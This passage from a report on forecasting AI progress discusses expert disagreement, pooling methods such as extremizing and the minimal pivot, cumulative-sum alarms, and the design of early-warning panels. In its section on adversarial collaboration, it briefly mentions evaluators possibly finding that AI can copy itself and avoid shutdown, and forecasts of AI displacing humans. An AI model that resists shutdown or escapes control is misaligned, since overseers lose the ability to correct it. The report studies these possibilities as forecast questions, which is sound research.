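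Researchers should interpret experts' forecasts for the next year separately from their forecasts for 2050. Long-range forecasts always depend heavily on priors, so an unchanged forecast for 2050 is weak evidence that experts have dismissed a jump in capability. If experts raise their short-range forecasts but not their long-range ones, researchers should ask why they expect progress to slow.

A distant median can also draw attention away from the chance that AGI will come early. The LEAP experts' median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it would come before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. They also gave a 20% chance that it would not come before 2100, so the overall chance by 2039 is about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. This figure is approximate because it multiplies medians from two questions, but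 a government deciding how to prepare for the 2030s would find it more useful than the 2050 median.

The median forecast can stay the same even when individual forecasts move a lot in opposite directions. Suppose five experts expect a milestone in 2032, 2038, 2045, 2055 and 2070. After a jump, the first two move to 2028 and 2031, the last two move to 2065 and 2090, and the median stays at 2045. Large moves in both directions also partly cancelled out on the LEAP panel, so readers should look at how many members moved each way and why.

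Forecasters' reasons can reverse the apparent meaning of a forecast. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a 2024 superforecaster baseline on the ForecastBench test by 2028, two years before the median expert did. Although this looks like optimism about AI, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little. The human baseline was fixed at its 2024 level, and many questions concerned weather, sports or finance, where AI benefits from plentiful data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in playing down the result, but the full LEAP report also described this disagreement about what the milestone would mean.

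### What to make of disagreement

Wide disagreement among experts could mean that nobody knows much, or that something unusual has happened. How to respond depends on which of the four causes described earlier is behind it. If experts read the same test result differently, a better test may settle the matter. If they are relying more on priors that already differed, or their priors have moved apart, another test score may not help much, and a reader has to judge which prior suits the field. If experts have always given news different weights, a wider spread is a sign that the surprise was large, which is a reason to investigate.

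Experts may also agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about its effects. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar for Anthropic's staff and other workers. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do. Among experts, however, Karger and colleagues found that economic forecasts differed mostly because of differing views on AI's effects. A jump in capability might bring the forecasts of Anthropic's staff and other workers closer together while leaving the experts' forecasts as far apart as before.

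The spread of forecasts also understates the uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters made up only about half of the total variance, so a reader who looked only at the spread would get a standard deviation about 30% too small (the square root of one half is about 0.7).

Discussion may do little to reduce disagreement that comes from priors. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) and eleven people concerned about AI read, made forecasts and talked. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

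The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even some of that movement did not come from the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had started to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

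Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both also expected AI to become powerful, giving a roughly 90% chance that it would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the record of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving others to extinction. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

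Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated that the answer would, on average, reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. That average includes the case where evaluators find no such capabilities, so an alarming result could still change some participants' views a great deal.

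Evidence may persuade sceptics more than argument does. To raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Four independent results, each four times as likely, would be enough. The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them, but they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Readers should therefore not expect debate alone to produce agreement, or assume that those who remain sceptical haven't listened.

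The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and it concerned an outcome that may be decades away. People closer to the middle might be easier to persuade. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

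Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. If ten experts revise their forecasts in the same week, some may be responding to the others, so a reader shouldn't count the revisions as ten independent judgements.

### When to correct the experts

Readers who think a panel has under-reacted have reason to hesitate before moving its forecast further. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that resisting overreaction to prominent news is "a discipline". When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures markets swung sharply towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no such signal, and they were right. Large jumps in technology are also rare. AI Impacts found that they occurred only about once in a thousand years on the average trend it studied,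 so someone who moved expert forecasts further after every impressive demonstration would usually be wrong.

Good Judgment's other example is weaker. In September 2025 its superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market implied a chance in the low 90s, and the cut came. If forecasts are scored by their squared error, a forecaster who says 100% when the market implies 92% must be right 24 times for every miss to match the market's score. One success is therefore little evidence that such confidence improves a forecaster's score.

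Restraint worked after the bank's collapse because forecasters had a better guide to the outcome than the headlines. The Fed makes its decisions at scheduled meetings and usually signals them in advance. Superforecasters also get frequent feedback on interest rates, so they can learn when to ignore the news. With AI benchmarks, a surprising score directly measures what people are trying to forecast, and no institution is trying to keep progress steady.

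Skill at forecasting other subjects doesn't seem to transfer well to AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave low probabilities to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve, and Alexander calls AI an anomaly because methods that work elsewhere seem to fail on it. AI forecasting systems have also underestimated AI progress, though Alexander says they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Some experts see no anomaly, and many of the misses stem from the same burst of progress, so they are not independent. Still, readers have better grounds for raising a panel's benchmark forecasts than its forecasts of GDP or employment, because predictions of little change in the economy have been accurate so far.

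A forecaster's good record also depends on how she worked. Good Judgment says that discussion and updating are essential to its superforecasters' method, and that teams consistently outperform individuals. A superforecaster who answers a survey question alone and never returns to it is not using that method, so her record may be a poor guide to how accurate her answer is, even on a familiar subject.

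People with good records on AI capability have been less accurate about politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents and write notes to themselves as they reasoned. But the ideologically divided internet in his scenario did not appear, and AI propaganda grew less than he expected. *AI 2027* has been roughly on track technically, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and several still compete.

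A reader who wants to know how AI will affect jobs by 2040, for example, could ask people who have forecast AI capability well what the systems will be able to do. The reader could then ask people who have forecast economic and political change well how quickly employers and governments will respond. Neither group has yet shown that it can forecast 14 years ahead.

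## How to design an expert panel that gives early warning

A panel can score well for accuracy and still be a poor warning system. Suppose 18 members give a 2% chance of a jump in AI capability next quarter and two members give 60%. The median is 2% and the average is 7.8%. If a jump follows 4% of such splits, the median will have the lower squared error over many quarters, because 2% is closer to 4% than 7.8% is. Suppose also that a government can prepare for a jump at a cost of $1 million, and that preparing saves $30 million if the jump comes. It should prepare whenever the chance is above 3.3%, so a 4% chance is enough, but it would prepare only if it used the average rather than the median.

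Using the median protected the Forecast Hub's ensembles from bad data during the pandemic, but it also reduced the influence of the one model that predicted Delta's rapid growth. A panel meant to give early warning should publish the average and the individual forecasts beside the median. It also needs a pooling rule that doesn't erase small probabilities.

### How extremizing amplifies a shared prior

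Researchers who pool probabilities often extremize the result, which usually means moving it away from 50% towards 0% or 100%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin example. Two experts know nothing about the coin's bias, so both start with a 50% chance of heads. Each then sees one flip land heads and raises her forecast to two thirds. If they saw the same flip, two thirds is also the right pooled forecast. If they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the right forecast is three quarters. Averaging gives two thirds either way, which is too close to 50% when the experts have separate information.

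A common version of the method works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

extremized log-odds = α × pooled log-odds

An α (alpha) of 2 squares the odds, so a pooled forecast of 70% becomes about 84%.

Extremizing works well on ordinary questions. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, tested it on 462 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, the research team that first selected superforecasters. Extremizing the average forecast cut its squared error from 0.098 to 0.061. The plain average was already on the right side of 50% for about 91% of the questions, so pushing it further from 50% usually helped. But Powell and colleagues also found that the more accurate pooling methods tended to make more extreme errors.

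Those errors matter most for a warning system. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance (odds of about 1 to 42) to the mathematical gold-medal result that AI later achieved. Extremizing that forecast by doubling its log-odds would have lowered it to about 0.06% (1 to 1,800). This adjustment would make sense if each superforecaster had separate reasons to doubt AI. If they mostly shared one belief about slow progress, extremizing would count that belief several times.

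The trouble comes from using 50% as the starting point. As Powell and colleagues note, extremizing should more precisely move a forecast away from the prior:

extremized log-odds = prior log-odds + α × (pooled log-odds − prior log-odds)

With an α of 2, a pooled forecast of 2.3% then becomes:

| Members' shared prior | Extremized forecast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 5.2% |

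If the members started at 1%, their evidence raised their forecasts, so extremizing should raise the pooled forecast further. Extremizing safely therefore requires asking the members for their priors.

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extends the method to quantities. In the earlier example, a hundred forecasters shared a prior of 10, and their separate readings of a true value of 30 moved the consensus only to 14. Moving it five times as far from the prior gives the correct value of 30. But suppose all hundred had relied on one faulty test that showed 30 when the truth was 12. Their consensus would again be 14, close to the truth, and the same correction would wrongly move it to 30.

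How much to extremize depends on how much information the members share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that the average forecast needs no extremizing when forecasters have identical information, but can need a lot when they have none in common. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) reports that the average of a superforecaster team often needs little or none, because its members are well informed and work together. The same is probably true of AI forecasters who read the same benchmark results and few newsletters.

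### Correcting for what members share

It is hard to know how much information a panel shares, but its members may have some idea. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for her own forecast and for a guess at the average forecast of everyone else. Their simplest correction, called the minimal pivot, is:

corrected forecast = consensus + (consensus − average guess about others)

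Suppose public information suggests that a technology will improve by 10 points. Half the panel knows nothing else and forecasts 10. The other half also has private evidence, which suggests 30 on average and deserves the same weight as the public information. These members forecast 20 on average, so the panel's consensus is 15.

The uninformed half of the panel guess that the others will say 10. A typical informed member also expects half the panel to say 10. She expects the other informed members' evidence to average 20, which is her own best estimate, so she expects them to forecast 15. Her guess for the whole panel is therefore 12.5. The average guess across the panel is 11.25, which is 3.75 below the consensus of 15. Adding that gap to the consensus gives a corrected forecast of 18.75. If the truth is 30, this is still too low, but it is closer than the consensus.

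The minimal pivot can also move a forecast in the opposite direction from extremizing. If a panel's average is 2.3% and its members guess that others will average 1.5%, the minimal pivot raises the forecast to 3.1%. If they guess 2.3%, the forecast stays at 2.3%. The method can't improve the forecast if nobody on the panel has private evidence of a break.

Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, reports that the minimal pivot did significantly better than the plain average in experiments, including two in real-world contexts. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, doubles the correction and compares both versions with the plain average on 12 data sets. When people estimated the calories in pictured food, the typical error was 419 calories with the plain average, 399 with the minimal pivot and 382 with the doubled correction. In a coin-flipping task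 designed to match the theory, the errors were 12.8, 10.7 and 9.4 percentage points. For first-round college basketball games, the error was nearly the same with all three methods. The doubled correction beat the plain average on all 12 data sets, but none of them involved a changing technology.

If a panel publishes its results every month, members may simply repeat last month's average when asked to guess what others will forecast. The minimal pivot would then add the panel's latest revision a second time. If the consensus had just risen from 10 to 14, the corrected forecast would be 18. This improves the forecast when the panel has been slow to absorb news, but worsens it when the panel has overreacted. The organisers should therefore ask for these guesses before they release any results.

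### Learning from a minority

Powell and colleagues look for informed minorities without asking any extra questions. If most forecasts sit close together and a few lie far above them, the distribution has a long upper tail, or positive skewness. Their formula adds this to the extremized average:

log-odds = a + b × log-odds of the average forecast + c × (excess skewness)^⅓

Excess skewness is the skewness beyond that of a beta distribution (a standard curve for probabilities) with the same mean and spread. The values of a, b and c come from past questions. A positive c means that contrarian minorities have tended to be right, so the formula moves the forecast towards them.

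On the geopolitical questions, c was positive, and squared error fell from 0.061 with ordinary extremizing to 0.046. The pooled forecast was on the right side of 50% for 95% of questions, up from 91%. On 500 general knowledge statements, squared error fell less, from 0.107 to 0.098.

But the formula may fail on the rare events that an early-warning panel is meant to catch. In the opening example, with 18 members at 2% and two at 60%, the skewness is 2.67. A beta distribution with the same mean and spread has a skewness of 2.87, since forecasts near zero can spread only upwards. The excess is therefore slightly negative, and the formula would push the forecast down. The fitted formula also extremizes more than before, multiplying the log-odds by 4.8 instead of 3.4. If the same two members had said 80% and the other 18 had said 25%, the excess would have been strongly positive.

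For rare breaks, treating a minority forecast as a reason to investigate is safer than letting a formula set its weight. The organisers could ask the two members who forecast 60% what they have seen and pass their reasons to the other 18, who would then forecast again. A contrarian may also be right only once, as the Delta model was.

### Fresh forecasts and frequent updaters

Old forecasts slow the change in a panel's average after a jump. Suppose six members last gave a probability three months ago, averaging 10%, and four have given one since the jump, averaging 40%. The unweighted average is 22%. If each forecast loses half its weight every month, the weighted average is about 35%.

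*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) found that forecasting teams beat a prediction market when the pooling method favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The plain average of forecasts had lost to the market. The paper reports the three adjustments together, so the result doesn't show how much favouring recent forecasts contributed. The people who answer first after a technological jump may also be those it impressed most. Asking everyone again avoids that bias, and weighting by date is a substitute when that isn't possible.

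Recruiting people who update often also helps. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 forecasters on 481 questions in a four-year geopolitical tournament. Those who made frequent, small updates had an average error score of 0.292, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, compared with 0.432 for those who made rare, large ones. The average forecaster made about two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at a time, while people who had already become superforecasters made about five and moved by 11 points.

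An early-warning panel should select people for how often they revisit a question and ignore the size of their updates. Forecasters who made small updates did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. When the researchers recalculated the scores with every update up to 30% smaller, accuracy fell, and about 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger updates. Nothing changed in most of the questions. Where something did change, the link between small updates and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant. The link between frequent updating and accuracy was similar in size to before, though less certain. Atanasov, Witkowski and their co-authors warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common.

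### An alarm for accumulating errors

Even a well-chosen panel can make a run of errors in one direction without anyone noticing, because each error looks ordinary. A cumulative-sum alarm, a method that factories use to detect a machine drifting out of adjustment, adds the errors up. It uses standardised errors, meaning the result minus the forecast, divided by the forecast's standard deviation:

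new total = previous total + standardised error − allowance

If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero. The allowance stops small errors from building up, and the alarm sounds when the total passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 2.5, four quarters of faster progress than expected might look like this:

| Quarter | Standardised error | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
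| 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

The alarm goes off in the fourth quarter, even though a well-calibrated panel would make an error as large as the biggest of these, in the same direction, about one time in 15. A second total, with the signs reversed, would detect slower-than-expected progress.

A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. The next table uses a standard approximation for independent errors that follow the bell curve. A "shift" means that results start to average one standard deviation above the forecasts.

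| Threshold | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |

With quarterly readings, a threshold of 2.5 gives a false alarm about every 17 years but takes 16 months to detect the shift. Monthly readings would cut that delay to between five and six months, if each month brought new information. Four tests of the same new model in one month should count as one reading.

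Overconfidence causes more false alarms. If the panel's stated standard deviations are half as large as they should be, false alarms come about every nine readings instead of every 69. Experts' ranges have often been too narrow, so the organisers should standardise errors by the panel's past misses rather than its stated standard deviations. They might also cap each standardised error at 2 so that one freak result can't set off the alarm, although a real jump would then take at least two readings to detect.

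The alarm is worth running on a simple trend forecast as well as on the panel's forecasts. If only the trend's alarm sounds, progress has departed from its old pace but the panel has kept up. If both sound, the panel has fallen behind too.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose a break begins in 5% of quarters, and a set of indicators catches 80% of breaks and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other quarters. That false alarm rate is roughly what seven unrelated series would produce with a threshold of 2.5. Over 1,000 quarters, the indicators would catch 40 of the 50 breaks and give 95 false alarms, so 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be right.

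A second indicator with the same accuracy helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. On average, both will sound in 32 of the 50 quarters with a break and in 9.5 of those without, so when both sound, the chance of a break is about 77%. If the first sounds and the second doesn't, the chance falls to about 9%. But anyone who waits for both will miss 18 of the 50 breaks, compared with 10 for someone who relies on the first alone.

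Two AI benchmarks are unlikely to be independent, because the same model release or testing flaw can affect both. Suppose the second indicator gives an alarm in 90% of the cases where the first indicator's alarm was right and 50% of the cases where it was wrong. When both give an alarm, they are then right only about 43% of the time. A better second indicator would use a different kind of evidence, such as company revenue or the share of research work that AI does inside a laboratory.

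The answer also depends on what counts as a break. AI Impacts counted jumps equal to a century of progress at the previous rate. If breaks were that rare, the first alarm would be right only 0.2% of the time. The assumed 5% chance of a break each quarter suits smaller changes of pace in a field that has already had several.

An alarm that is right only 30% of the time is still useful if the response is cheap. LEAP pays each expert roughly $167 per survey, so asking 100 people to forecast again would cost about $17,000. The indicators above would trigger an alarm about once every 22 months, and the panel would spend around $56,000 on extra surveys for each real break it caught. An expensive response, such as halting a project, should wait for the new forecasts or for separate evidence.

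### AI forecasters as extra members

AI systems could answer such surveys much faster than people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 blog post, concludes that the best AI and human forecasters are too close to tell apart. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, an AI came third, behind two people. One system took five minutes and $8 to forecast whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. A panel could run a system like this every day and ask people only when the system's forecast moved sharply.

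The panel could also run the same AI system twice after a surprising result, once with the result and once without it. The difference between the two forecasts would measure how much the system's forecast depends on the new evidence, as long as the system can't find the result online during the second run. Researchers can't do this with human members because people can't forget what they have read.

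However, several AI forecasters may add little independent information. On the question about colds, two companies' systems answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster answered 5–10%. They may all have been right, or they may have shared the same sources and assumptions. Developers usually build these systems on a few leading models trained on much the same text. If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would:

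effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

A panel should therefore report AI forecasts separately and never extremize them as if they were independent opinions. According to the blog post, there is also less evidence about how well these systems forecast long-range, society-wide and very unusual events, which is a serious gap for a panel meant to notice a break.

### A specification for the panel

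LEAP already has several of the features that such a panel needs. The table compares a fuller design with the nearest current practice.

| Feature | Nearest current practice | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate answers for the prior, the new evidence and the combined forecast | LEAP members give a forecast and their reasons | Proposed |
| Forecasts made in advance, conditional on possible results | METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 18 people | Small pilot |
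| A fixed core of members | LEAP questions the same people repeatedly | In use; it lets researchers measure revisions |
| A new survey within a week of a trigger | LEAP runs surveys about once a month | Proposed |
| A trend forecast beside the panel's | The institute scored its 2022 tournament against simple trends | Tested; trends were hard to beat |
| Full probability distributions | LEAP usually asks for a median and quartiles | Long used in surveys of economists |
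| AI forecasters as extra members | Metaculus tournaments include them | Tested on short-range questions |

Full distributions matter because an early warning may not show up in medians and quartiles. A panel member could raise the probability of a date before 2030 from 5% to 15% and still give a median of 2045 and quartiles of 2038 and 2055. A survey that recorded only those three dates would show no change.

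The organisers should start a new survey when the cumulative total passes its threshold, when a result falls outside the panel's 90% range, or when one of the results named in the conditional questions occurs. Members should answer alone first, so that their forecasts are independent, and then again after reading one another's reasons. If a member's revision differs from her conditional forecast, the organisers can ask her why. They can replace members who leave, but should calculate revisions only for people who answered both surveys.

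In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues propose a similar system on a larger scale. They want frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters build checkable track records. They also call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities rather than only extend trends, and for questions about how forecasts would change under different policies. Their examples of triggers for reassessment include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and automating more than half of AI research.

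Those two triggers would come late, since AI research could speed up a great deal before AI had automated half of it. Using smaller forecast errors as triggers would give warning sooner. Sarma and colleagues also want AI laboratories to track how much of their research AI does, in a standard format that they could later share. METR's November assessment depended on data of that kind, which no outside panel could have seen.

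Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would automatically set off a policy. They note that AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy, and that people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it. A trigger that only starts a new survey largely avoids this objection, because nobody has to agree in advance on what the result means or what a government should do about it.

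Their proposals are a research agenda, and they have not tested the whole system. They also say that nobody has settled how to use forecasters' records on short-range questions to weight their long-range forecasts. The evidence for the pooling methods is better, but it comes mostly from geopolitics, trivia and estimation tasks. A cheap first test would be to run the alarm and the pooling rules on forecasts that LEAP and earlier tournaments have already collected. Researchers would have to fix the thresholds before looking at the outcomes, because otherwise they could choose settings that catch every past jump. They would also have to include measures on which progress was slow, to learn how often the alarm goes off falsely.
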